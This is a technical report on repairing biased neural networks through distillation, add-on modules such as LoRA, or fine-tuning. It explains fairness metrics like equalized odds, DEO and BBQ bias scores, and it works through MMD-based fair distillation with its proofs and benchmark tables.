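# Debiasing trained neural networks by distillation, add-on modules or fine-tuning

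## What a biased model is and the three ways to repair one

Debiasing a trained neural network means changing it so that its results depend less on characteristics such as sex, race or age. The network might screen job applications, label faces in photographs or answer questions in plain language. Engineers can debias it by training a new network that learns from the old one (distillation), attaching extra layers that correct it (an add-on module), or training its existing weights further (fine-tuning).

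For repairing a model, the relevant meaning of "bias" is unintended behaviour that comes from correlations in the training data. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word this way in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, a survey of 95 debiasing methods. Statisticians also use "bias" for a skewed estimate, and engineers use it for a constant that a network adds to a layer's output.

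### Classifiers and protected attributes

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a CV, to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels.

Most of a neural network's layers form the backbone, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features. A final layer, often a single matrix multiplication, turns those features into a score for each class. A repair can change either part. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) describes retraining only the final layer, while *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) targets the features. If a repair changes only the final layer, the backbone may still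 encode an applicant's sex in its features, even though the final layer no longer uses that information.

A protected attribute is a characteristic that should not affect how a model treats people. Which attributes count as protected is partly a social decision. Parraga and colleagues point out that a postcode may need protection because it can serve as a proxy for ethnicity, while ethnicity itself can be a legitimate input in medical diagnosis.

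Deleting the attribute from the data rarely solves the problem, because other inputs predict the attribute. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these inputs "redundant encodings". Image data usually has no column to delete. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that the attribute is implicit in the pixels, and that the labels researchers use for it often record an annotator's guess about the person in the picture.

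Dehdashtian and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a label and an attribute may be correlated in the training data. The correlation may be spurious, meaning that it appears in the data but not in the world. A model can then stop using the attribute without losing real information. In other cases the two really are related, and making predictions independent of the attribute must reduce accuracy.

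### Equalized odds and DEO

Fairness has many competing definitions. The most common in work on repairing classifiers is equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced. A model satisfies equalized odds if its prediction Ŷ is independent of the protected attribute A given the true label Y. This means that among people with the same true label, predictions do not depend on the protected attribute.

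Suppose a hiring screen passes or rejects applicants from two groups, A and B. It is correct when it passes a qualified applicant or rejects an unqualified one.

| True label | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Unqualified | 80% | 85% | 5 points |

Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero, so this screen fails. Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who merit the good outcome. In the hiring case, it requires only the 20-point gap to be zero.

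Jung and colleagues turned the condition into two numbers that work for any count of classes. For each class y, find the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups a and a′:

gap(y) = max over a, a′ of | P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | A = a′, Y = y) |

The difference of equalized odds, or DEO, then comes in two versions:

DEO_M = the largest gap(y) over all classes

DEO_A = the average gap(y) over all classes

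For the hiring screen, DEO_M is 20 points and DEO_A is (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5 points. Jung and colleagues report both because DEO_M reflects only the worst class, while DEO_A can dilute a serious failure in one class among many. Comparing overall accuracy is weaker than either measure. If half the applicants in each group are qualified, the screen is right 85% of the time for group A and 77.5% for group B, a gap of only 7.5 points even though the gap among qualified applicants is 20 points.

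With three or more classes, a DEO of zero does not guarantee full equalized odds. A model could misclassify two groups equally often but make different kinds of errors, putting the misclassified members of one group in a much worse class.

Equalized odds allows groups to have different pass rates when they contain different shares of qualified people. Demographic parity, the rival condition, requires equal pass rates even then, and Hardt and colleagues objected that it can rule out even a perfect predictor. A weakness of equalized odds is that it assumes the label is correct. If "qualified" records the judgments of past managers who underrated group B, a screen can reproduce those judgments exactly and still have a DEO of zero.

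### Worst-group accuracy

DEO measures the difference between groups, not how well either group fares. A model that rejects every applicant is wrong about all the qualified applicants and right about all the unqualified ones in both groups, so its DEO is zero.

Researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups defined by both label and attribute. The hiring screen has four such groups, and its worst-group accuracy is 70%, for qualified applicants in group B.

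Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how far worst-group accuracy can fall below the average. They trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in the celebrity photographs of the CelebA dataset. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. On new pictures, the network's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. In their Waterbirds test, which pairs most waterbirds with water backgrounds and most landbirds with land, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The same networks were almost perfect for every group on the training pictures, so the failure appeared only on new data. A repair therefore needs to be tested on pictures that were not used to make it.

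The same repair can affect DEO and worst-group accuracy very differently. Hardt and colleagues described a repair that involves no training. It keeps the model but randomly changes some of its decisions, at a rate that depends on the person's group. If half the applicants are qualified and all mistakes count equally, the best such rule for the hiring screen rejects about 22% of the group A applicants whom the screen had passed, and passes fewer than 1% of the group B applicants whom it had rejected. Both groups then have 70.2% accuracy on qualified applicants and 84.4% on unqualified ones.

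DEO_M has fallen from 20 points to zero, but worst-group accuracy has risen only from 70% to 70.2%, and the acceptance rate for qualified people in group A has dropped by almost 20 points. This is almost entirely levelling down, which means closing the gap by making results worse for the better-served group without helping the other. The rule uses only the screen's yes-or-no output, so it cannot identify the qualified people in group B whom the screen rejected. Retraining could identify them, because it can change what the network computes from the application.

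### Bias scores for language models

A language model that answers in free text has no fixed set of classes, and its failures often take the form of stereotypes. The usual test for these comes from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which provides templates that expand into 58,492 multiple-choice questions, each about two people from different social groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2024) extended it to Open-BBQ, which adds fill-in-the-blank and short-answer versions.

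Each question has an ambiguous form and a disambiguated form. In one example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The ambiguous form doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it cannot be determined. The disambiguated form adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, so the right answer is the grandson. A model that still picks the grandfather relies on a stereotype despite the evidence.

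The bias score compares how often the model gives the stereotyped answer with how often it gives the opposite one. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) expresses it using three counts: n_bias for stereotyped answers, n_anti for opposite answers, and n_none for answers that name neither person.

Disambiguated: s = (n_bias − n_anti) / (n_bias + n_anti)

Ambiguous: s = (n_bias − n_anti) / (n_bias + n_anti + n_none)

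Both scores run from −1, where every answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, where every answer follows it. Suppose a model faces 100 ambiguous questions, declines to choose on 60, gives the stereotyped answer on 30 and the opposite on 10. Its score is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. Parrish and colleagues get the same number by multiplying the score among the 40 answers that name someone, 0.5, by the error rate, 0.4. They scale by the error rate because a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs.

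Two design details help prevent misleading scores. Every template also has a reversed question ("who is good at math?" beside "who is bad at math?"), so simply preferring to name one group doesn't improve a model's score. The disambiguated questions catch a model that always refuses to choose. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) explains that such a model would look unbiased on ambiguous questions alone. It gets every disambiguated question wrong, and its bias score on those questions is undefined because the denominator is zero, so the score means little without accuracy beside it.

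Scores tend to be much higher on ambiguous questions. Liu and colleagues measured 0.436 for GPT-4o on ambiguous short-answer questions about age, against 0.099 on the disambiguated versions. When the ambiguous questions had multiple-choice options, the score was 0.308. Saito and colleagues found a similar score for age, 0.465, in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes. LLaDA's average over eleven social categories was 0.171. They also ran three diffusion language models under 24 text-generation settings, and each model's scores varied by more than 40% even though its weights didn't change. A reported drop after a repair is therefore hard to interpret unless the settings stayed the same, and even then it may hold only for those settings.

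Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove a model is unbiased. Each category has at most a few dozen templates, and the stereotypes are those of the English-speaking United States. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) applies the same formulas to a Filipino benchmark.

### One-step and two-step training

Parraga and colleagues sort debiasing methods by when they intervene. Some methods change the data before training, for instance by resampling it. One-step training builds fairness into the same run that trains the model for its task, for instance by adding a fairness penalty to the loss. Two-step training adds a second phase to make an existing biased model fairer. Inferential methods change the prompt or shift the model's internal vectors without any training. The random adjustment of the hiring screen is an inferential method.

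Two-step training was the smaller field in 2022, with fewer than 20 of the 95 methods. The survey divides it into the three routes:

- **Distillation** trains a new network, the student, to match the outputs or internal features of the biased one, the teacher, while an extra term in the loss discourages the student from relying on the protected attribute.
- **Fair modules**, or add-on modules, are extra trainable layers before, inside or after the original network, whose own weights usually stay frozen. An adapter is a common kind: a small two-layer module inside each layer of a larger network.
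- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of some or all of the existing weights, with no lasting change to the architecture.

In their survey, Parraga and colleagues use "pre-trained" to mean that a model has already learned the final task, which can mislead readers who know the word from elsewhere. An image network trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, does not qualify. If an engineer then trains that network with a fairness penalty to screen applicants, the researchers classify this as one-step training, because no biased screening model existed beforehand.

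Most current work starts from general-purpose models, which are harder to distinguish from task-trained ones. Saito and colleagues, for example, repaired general chat models. A chat model has no single final task, but it answers questions about grandfathers and telephones from the start, with a measurable bias. This report covers repairs to both kinds of model and uses the terms "task-trained" and "general-purpose" where the difference affects a result.

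### LoRA and other borderline cases

The boundary between a module and fine-tuning runs through the middle of one very popular technique. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheap way to adapt large language models. Let W be one of the network's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is far smaller than d or k. (This A is a matrix and has nothing to do with the protected attribute.) The corrected matrix is

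W′ = W + BA

up to a constant scaling factor. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the two thin matrices hold 65,536 numbers between them, against 16.8 million in W. Training starts with B at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was.

Multiplying an input x by W′ gives the same result as computing Wx and BAx separately and adding them, so an engineer can merge the correction into the original matrix. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the older adapters cannot be merged this way because they come after the matrix multiplication and contain a nonlinear step, whereas LoRA's correction is linear and runs alongside the multiplication.

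Merging also affects speed. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on single short inputs. Adapters raised the time from 19.8 milliseconds to between 23.9 and 25.8, while a merged LoRA model ran as fast as an ordinary fine-tuned one. An unmerged correction slows a model down. In tests by Saito and colleagues, one evaluation took 127 minutes with the base model and about 156 with LoRA attached.

Leaving the correction unmerged, however, lets the operator switch it off or keep many corrections for one base model, an arrangement that *S-LoRA* (2023) was built to serve. LoRA therefore counts as an add-on module while it stays detachable and as fine-tuning once someone has merged it. The model's outputs are the same either way, apart from rounding, but merging affects who can undo the repair. Anyone who has BA can subtract it from W′ to recover the original, biased matrix, but a user who receives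 only W′ cannot.

Retraining the existing final layer counts as fine-tuning, even though the backbone stays frozen. Adding a new layer on top of the old final layer counts as an add-on module. Pruning, which deletes weights that seem to drive biased predictions, counts as fine-tuning, as in the survey.

Self-distillation can fit more than one of these categories. In one method that Saito and colleagues tested, a single network is the teacher when its LoRA correction is switched off and the student when the correction is on. "Distillation" refers to what the model learns from, and "LoRA" to where the change is stored. Such a method therefore belongs with distillation when the question is about the training signal, but the LoRA rule applies when the question is how much of the network has changed or whether the repair can be removed.

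## Why repair a trained model instead of training a fair one

Instead of repairing a biased model, developers can train a fair one from the start, either by fixing the data or by adding a fairness penalty to the original training run. Each approach has serious arguments in its favor.

### The case for fixing the data and the first training run

Parraga and colleagues call data the main source of avoidable bias, and the link can be measured. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines a huge collection of captioned web images and two kinds of model trained on it or similar data: CLIP, which matches pictures to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. A linear formula based on how often each concept appeared with women or men in the data predicted 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few concepts appeared with non-white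 people.

If the bias comes from the training data, repairing the model leaves its cause in place. An engineer who repairs a hiring screen has to choose an attribute and a measure, such as gender and the gap in pass rates between qualified men and women. Other associations that the screen learned from its training records can remain, and the next model trained on those records will learn them all again.

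Adding a fairness penalty during initial training can help even when the data remain biased. Sulaiman and Roy (2023), in *The Fairness Stitch*, write that building fairness into training addresses the problem "at a fundamental level". Training then balances accuracy and fairness from the start, so the network need not first learn a solution that depends on the protected attribute.

The case for correcting bias early is stronger for general-purpose models, because many applications can be built on one biased model. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, found that the biases of pretrained language models carried over when people adapted the models through prompts alone. None of the prompt-based remedies they tested reduced this carryover consistently across models, tasks and groups. They argue for correcting the pretrained model itself, which doesn't require training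 it again from scratch. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a repair to base models that also worked when its weight changes were applied to their instruction-tuned versions.

### The case for repair

The argument for repair has four premises:

1. People often discover a bias only after training has finished, and sometimes after the model is in use.
2. By then they may lack the data or the budget to train again.
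3. Training again discards useful things that the model has learned.
4. Fairness penalties in the first run don't work reliably on large networks anyway.

Bias can be discovered late because a model may show no accuracy gap between groups on its training data, as with the hair-colour networks of Sagawa and colleagues. But a test on held-out data, broken down by group, would reveal many of these gaps before release. Late discovery is a better reason to repair a model when nobody thought to test for the bias, or when the engineer received the model from someone else.

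Many small vision models can be retrained on a small budget. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, could train an ImageNet model in about one hour on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, needed 12 to 14 hours on two V100s for a chest X-ray model. With training times this short, an engineer can retrain several times and compare the results. Cost is a greater obstacle for large language models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which investigates whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from later training, acknowledges that pretraining models from scratch could have strengthened its claims but rules this out because of the cost.

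Missing training data can make it hard to retrain a model of any size. Salman and colleagues point out that engineers often download vision models trained on proprietary photographs. An engineer might easily afford to retrain such a model but not have the photographs.

An engineer who retrains a model from scratch loses accuracy when labelled examples are scarce, but loses little except time if all the original data is still available. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, compared networks that started from pretrained weights with networks that started from random ones, using celebrity photographs from CelebA. With less than the full set of about 130,000 pictures, the networks trained from scratch were fairer but less accurate. With the full set, both kinds of network had the same accuracy and bias.

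### Large networks can overfit a fairness penalty

The fourth premise rests mainly on the experiments of Cherepanova and colleagues. One of their penalties adds the difference between two groups' average losses to the ordinary loss:

total loss = L + α | L_men − L_women |

Here α sets how much the difference counts. The researchers tried this and other methods on face recognition and on chest X-rays.

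For face recognition, they trained networks on more than 185,000 CelebA photographs of 9,177 people. They then measured accuracy on new photographs of those people and on 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training data. The table gives men's accuracy minus women's, in percentage points. ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 are smaller and larger versions of a standard image network.

| Network and training method | Training photos | New photos, same people | New people |
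|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18, penalty with α = 0.5 | −0.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, penalty with α = 1 | −1.3 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary training | 1.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| ResNet-152, wider margin for women | 0.4 | 1.4 | 8.1 |

The penalty removed the gap on the training photographs but barely changed it for new people. The last row shows a different method, which forces the network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin during training. It appeared to work on new photographs of people from the training set, so an engineer who tested only on those would have released the worse model. For new people, it nearly doubled the gap, and women's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

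The X-ray evidence is weaker. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a network to detect five conditions, using about 179,000 images. They compared its performance on men and women by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. With ordinary training, the average gap between the sexes was 0.002 on the training images and 0.047 on the test images. With an equalized odds penalty, the gap was still 0.002 on the training images but 0.087 on the test images. However, the test set had only 234 images, about 105 of them from women, so a few patients could shift the result considerably. On a separate validation set of roughly 45,000 images, there was little inequality to remove, and the gap was 0.007 with or without the penalty.

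One explanation for such failures is that the penalty shrinks toward zero when a network fits every training example, because both groups' losses approach zero and so does the difference between them. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) call this an "illusion of fairness" in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They studied MinDiff, a fairness method in Google's TensorFlow software, and concluded that it is likely to be ineffective on networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

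This can't fully explain the face recognition results. With α at 0.5, the smaller network identified only about 80% of the training photographs correctly for each sex, down from 97.7% for men and 94.7% for women, so the penalty was plainly active. It equalised the results for the people in the training set but not for anyone else. Reserving a tenth of the training photographs for the penalty didn't solve the problem either. The gap for new people went from 4.8 points to 4.3 with a weak penalty and to 6.0 with a stronger one.

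Later work confirmed the problem and offered some ways to reduce it. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports it for every method tested on COMPAS, a dataset about American criminal defendants, particularly when training data were scarce. Veldanda and colleagues found that MinDiff does improve fairness in smaller networks, and that under some fairness limits these networks made fewer errors than larger ones. *FIFA* (2022) presents a training method whose fairness carries over better to new data, but warns that many settings still need better data.

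Cherepanova and colleagues also had some success with a crude method, randomly swapping the identity labels on 30% of the men's photographs while training the smaller network. The accuracy gap between men and women for new people fell from 4.6 points to 3.0, and women's accuracy rose slightly, from 88.6% to 89.4%. When they swapped half the labels, the gap fell to 1.3 points, but almost entirely because men's accuracy dropped to 90%.

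A repair can also overfit if it applies a penalty to every weight of a large network using a small dataset, which weakens the argument that repair avoids overfitting. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* addresses this by training the network normally, then applying the penalty only to the final layer, which has far fewer weights with which to memorise the data.

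### Bias can pass from pretraining to the task model

Few engineers train a network from scratch. Even the X-ray network began with weights trained on ImageNet. If those weights are biased, the model may inherit the bias even when its first training run on the task is careful and uses clean data.

Salman and colleagues use a simple linear model to show why further training on clean data can fail to remove a bias. The model scores an input x as w · x, where w holds its weights, and each training step on a new example changes w by some multiple of x. Suppose v is a feature that none of the new examples contain, so that v · x = 0 for all of them. Then v · w never changes, and the model keeps whatever dependence on v it had before.

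To test this in deep networks, the researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained a network on the result. They then adapted the network to new tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still made the adapted networks more likely to misclassify it, though the effect was weaker when the researchers retrained the whole network than when they retrained only the final layer. They also tried adding squares at random to the new training data, so that the squares were unrelated to the labels. This removed the bias when all the weights could change, but not when the backbone was frozen.

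A more realistic experiment trained a network on two sets of face pictures in turn. In the first set, which had 10,000 pictures, 80% of the young people were women and 80% of the old people were men. The second had equal numbers of young women, old women, young men and old men. After training on the second set, the network still relied on gender to judge age more than a network whose first set had been balanced, even when the second round of training could change all the weights.

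Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic. They deliberately pretrained a network to tell men from women, then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 other attributes with 1,024 pictures each. For seven attributes, the fine-tuned network was no more biased than the most biased of three networks that had not been pretrained to classify gender. It was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The network was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender or harder to see than gender, and when there were few fine-tuning pictures. The extra bias disappeared with about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

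They then changed the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and the most accurate network wrongly detected eye bags 46 percentage points more often in men than in women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut that difference to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. Giving more weight to existing pictures, without collecting new ones, had a similar but smaller effect.

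Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because Salman's team froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment but not the face experiment, where some bias survived full retraining on balanced data. Balanced data may not be enough in some cases, and Wang and Russakovsky themselves recommend sometimes over-correcting.

For CLIP, *From Global to Local* (2025) goes further and calls pretraining bias "largely irrelevant" to bias in later tasks. The bias of the original models did not reliably predict which adapted models would be most biased. The paper argues that different CLIP models converge on the same internal representation when adapted to the same language model. This is compatible with the LAION results, which concern CLIP before adaptation.

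### Where bias enters large language models

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then post-train it on example conversations, human preferences and tasks with checkable answers to turn it into a useful assistant. Recent studies disagree about which phase affects bias more.

The strongest evidence that post-training changes a model's biases comes from studies of hiring. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 models artificial candidates for 177 occupations. Compared with otherwise identical candidates, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. In ten models compared before and after post-training, the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly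 quintupled, and the disability penalty grew by 152%. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports shifts in the same direction for race and sex, and a shift against applicants over 40.

The pretrained models were not necessarily fair. They barely responded to qualifications either, and post-training increased the weight on every qualification by 235–352%. Some of the growth in bias may simply have come from the models starting to use the information they were given. The disability penalty grew proportionally less than the weight on qualifications did. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that favouritism towards particular countries also appeared mostly after post-training, but they could not rule out hidden preferences in the pretrained models.

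Other studies find that post-training leaves much of the original pattern in place. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that it generally raised the level of expertise in models' answers without much changing the ranking of demographic groups. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that the distribution across layers of internal units linked to social bias hardly changed over eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) examines arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, rather than protected attributes. During Olmo 3's post-training, preferences that survived rewording grew only from 9.8% to 12.6% of questions, while those that depended on the wording grew from 8.0% to 38.9%.

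In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked versions of Olmo 3 for stories about workers of unstated gender. By the end of post-training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 3.14 times those for the pretrained model, yet the differences between stereotypically male and female jobs persisted. The data for the first post-training stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, too few to explain the shift. Balancing those words would probably not have prevented it, which is a problem for the view that developers should make models fair through their training data.

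Measured bias also depends on the type of test. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) found that post-trained models judged marginalised groups more favourably when a description stated the person's attributes, while negative biases persisted in less explicit tests.

The developer of a language model can also redo post-training, the second round of training, without repeating the pretraining, which is an option between repair and starting again. Redoing it could change much of the unequal treatment in hiring, though probably less of the underlying stereotyping. A company that receives only the finished model usually can't rerun either phase, so it has to repair the model or choose another.

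## Training a new student from the biased teacher

A company with a trained but biased model can use it as the teacher for a new network, the student. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would also reproduce its bias, so debiasing by distillation requires adding a term to the loss or changing the teacher's signal to keep the bias out.

### Softened outputs and the distillation loss

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the usual form of distillation in 2015, and engineers mostly use it to compress large models. A label such as "dog" gives only the right class, while a teacher's output gives a probability for every class and so shows, for example, that a particular dog looks a little like a cat and hardly like a truck.

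The network computes these probabilities from raw scores, one score z_i for each class i. In distillation, a temperature T first divides the scores:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the teacher gives a picture scores of 6 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. The probabilities then depend on the temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Dog | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
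| 4 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 40 | 36.2% | 32.7% | 31.1% |

At a temperature of 1, the student learns little from the two wrong classes because their probabilities are so small. A temperature of 4 makes the difference between cat and truck visible, while a temperature of 40 makes all the probabilities nearly equal.

The student learns from the true labels and the teacher's softened outputs together. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, write the loss as a weighted sum:

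L_total = α · L_distillation + (1 − α) · L_classification

The first term measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and the second is the ordinary loss on the true labels. α is set to 0.8, which gives the teacher's outputs four times the weight of the labels.

Most students are smaller than their teachers because distillation is usually meant to produce a model that takes less compute to run. But a student trained to reduce its teacher's bias can be the same size. Jung and colleagues used the same architecture for both networks in MMD-based Fair Distillation (MFD), still the clearest example of debiasing by training a new student.

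### Useful features in a biased teacher

Jung and colleagues assume that a biased network has also learned useful features. A network that classifies faces as attractive or not may rely heavily on skin colour, but it may also have learned to recognise face shape, which is informative for every group. Training a new network from scratch with a fairness penalty discards both. A student that took over only the features common to all groups should be fairer than the teacher and more accurate than a network trained from scratch.

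The first test used CIFAR-10S, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles in which colour stands in for a protected attribute. In five of the ten classes, 4,000 of the 5,000 training pictures are grey and 1,000 are in colour. The other five classes have the opposite proportions. A network trained on these pictures learns to use greyness as evidence of what the object is. The test set contains every picture in both grey and colour, which reveals this reliance on colour.

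The researchers trained an unbiased teacher on both versions of every training picture. They then trained four students on the skewed pictures, each with a different signal from the teacher:

- the teacher's features for the same picture that the student received
- the average of its features for the colour and grey versions
- its features for the grey version only
- its features for the colour version only

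All four students were more accurate than a network trained on the skewed pictures alone. DEO_M measures the largest gap in accuracy between the groups in any class, and it was lowest for the student that imitated averaged features. The student that imitated features of the same picture still had a high DEO_M, even though its teacher was unbiased. An unbiased teacher is therefore not enough, since the student can still learn the bias from its own training data.

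The experiment supports averaging over groups, but its teacher wasn't biased, so it cannot show that averaging would also help with a biased teacher. It also requires each picture in both versions. Ordinary photographs don't come in such pairs for race or sex, so MFD compares whole groups instead of matched pictures.

### How MFD compares features

For each class y, MFD takes the teacher's features for all groups together, written p_y^T. It then measures how far the student's features for each group a in that class, written p_{a,y}^S, are from them:

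L_MFD = Σ_y Σ_a D²(p_y^T, p_{a,y}^S)

total loss = L_classification + (λ/2) · L_MFD

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. In the hiring screen, there would be one term for qualified applicants from group A and another for those from group B. Both terms would pull the student's features towards the same target, the teacher's features for all qualified applicants.

Jung and colleagues expect this averaging to remove the features specific to one group. But the average pools the two groups' features, so if the teacher's features for the two groups form separate clusters, the target contains both clusters. The student can match the target only by spreading each group's features over the whole pool in the same way, so that an applicant's position in feature space no longer indicates their group.

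The distance D is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It looks for the function, within a set F of smooth functions, whose average differs most between two distributions p and q:

D(p, q) = sup over f in F of ( E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x′)] )

In practice no search is necessary. MFD uses a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

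k(x, x′) = exp( −‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² )

With this kernel, the squared MMD between two samples is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

MMD can detect differences between groups that comparing averages would miss. Suppose each person has a single feature, with values 0 and 2 in group A and 1 and 1 in group B. Both averages are 1. With σ at 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within group A, 1 within group B and 0.607 between them, so the squared MMD is about 0.355. It is above zero because group A is spread out and group B is not, a difference that a later layer could use.

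The researchers applied the penalty to the last features before the final layer. They also filled each training batch with equal numbers of pictures from every combination of group and class, repeating some where necessary, because a batch with only two or three people from a group gives a poor estimate of the distance. This balancing greatly affected the results.

### What the two lemmas prove

The first lemma concerns imitation. If p(a, y) is the share of examples in group a and class y, then

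Σ_y Σ_a p(a, y) · D²(p_y^T, p_{a,y}^S) ≥ D²(p^T, p^S)

When every combination of group and class is equally common, the left side is the MFD penalty up to a constant factor. The right side is the distance between all the teacher's features and all the student's. Reducing the penalty therefore limits how far the student's features can be from the teacher's overall.

The proof has two steps. First, the average of the squared distances is at least as large as the square of the average distance. Second, the average distance is at least as large as the overall distance, because f can be chosen separately for each combination when computing the average, but must be the same for all combinations when computing the overall distance.

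The second lemma concerns fairness. For each class y, with |A| groups,

Σ_a D²(p_y^T, p_{a,y}^S) ≥ (1 / 2|A|) · Σ_{a,a′} D²(p_{a,y}^S, p_{a′,y}^S)

The right side adds up the distances between the student's own groups. With two groups, the lemma amounts to the fact that if both are within a distance d of the same target, they are at most 2d apart. For the general proof, Jung and colleagues treat each distribution as a point. The sum of squared distances from several points to a target is smallest when the target is their mean, and that minimum equals the right side.

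If the penalty reaches zero, the student's features have the same distribution in every group within a class, so the model satisfies equalized odds whatever its final layer. In practice, training does not reduce the penalty to zero, and the lemmas do not give an expected DEO for a small penalty. The guarantee also applies only to the data on which the penalty is small, so MFD can overfit as other fairness penalties do.

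The second proof does not depend on where the target came from. Any fixed target shared by all groups would bring the groups together, even one from a badly biased network or from no trained network at all. The theory uses the teacher only in the first lemma, as a source of accuracy.

An experiment by Jung and colleagues fits this reading well. They trained teachers on increasingly skewed versions of CIFAR-10S and used each to train a student on data with the original skew. The teachers became less fair and less accurate, yet the students' DEO_M stayed almost the same. All the students were more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same data. The researchers take these results as evidence that MFD extracts the common features from even a heavily biased teacher. The accuracy results support this, but any common target would be expected to keep DEO_M steady.

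### Does the teacher do the work?

Jung and colleagues also tested MFD on two face datasets. On UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 pictures, the networks sorted people into three age bands, with race (four groups) as the protected attribute. On CelebA, the networks predicted whether annotators had called a celebrity attractive, with sex as the protected attribute. That label records the annotators' taste, so a low DEO means only that the model's predictions match their labels equally often for men and women.

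The table gives accuracy, then DEO_M, both in per cent. MFD-F is a version of MFD that has no teacher and brings the student's groups directly towards one another. Balanced sampling uses the same evenly filled batches as MFD but has no teacher or MMD penalty.

| Method | CIFAR-10S | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.62 / 31.32 | 74.54 / 39.25 | 78.33 / 21.81 |
| Plain distillation | 80.34 / 34.12 | 76.17 / 41.25 | 78.64 / 22.54 |
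| Balanced sampling | 82.69 / 7.13 | 75.23 / 38.50 | 79.67 / 5.22 |
| MFD-F | 82.45 / 6.18 | 72.42 / 35.00 | 79.84 / 2.98 |
| MFD | 82.77 / 6.08 | 74.69 / 28.50 | 80.15 / 5.86 |

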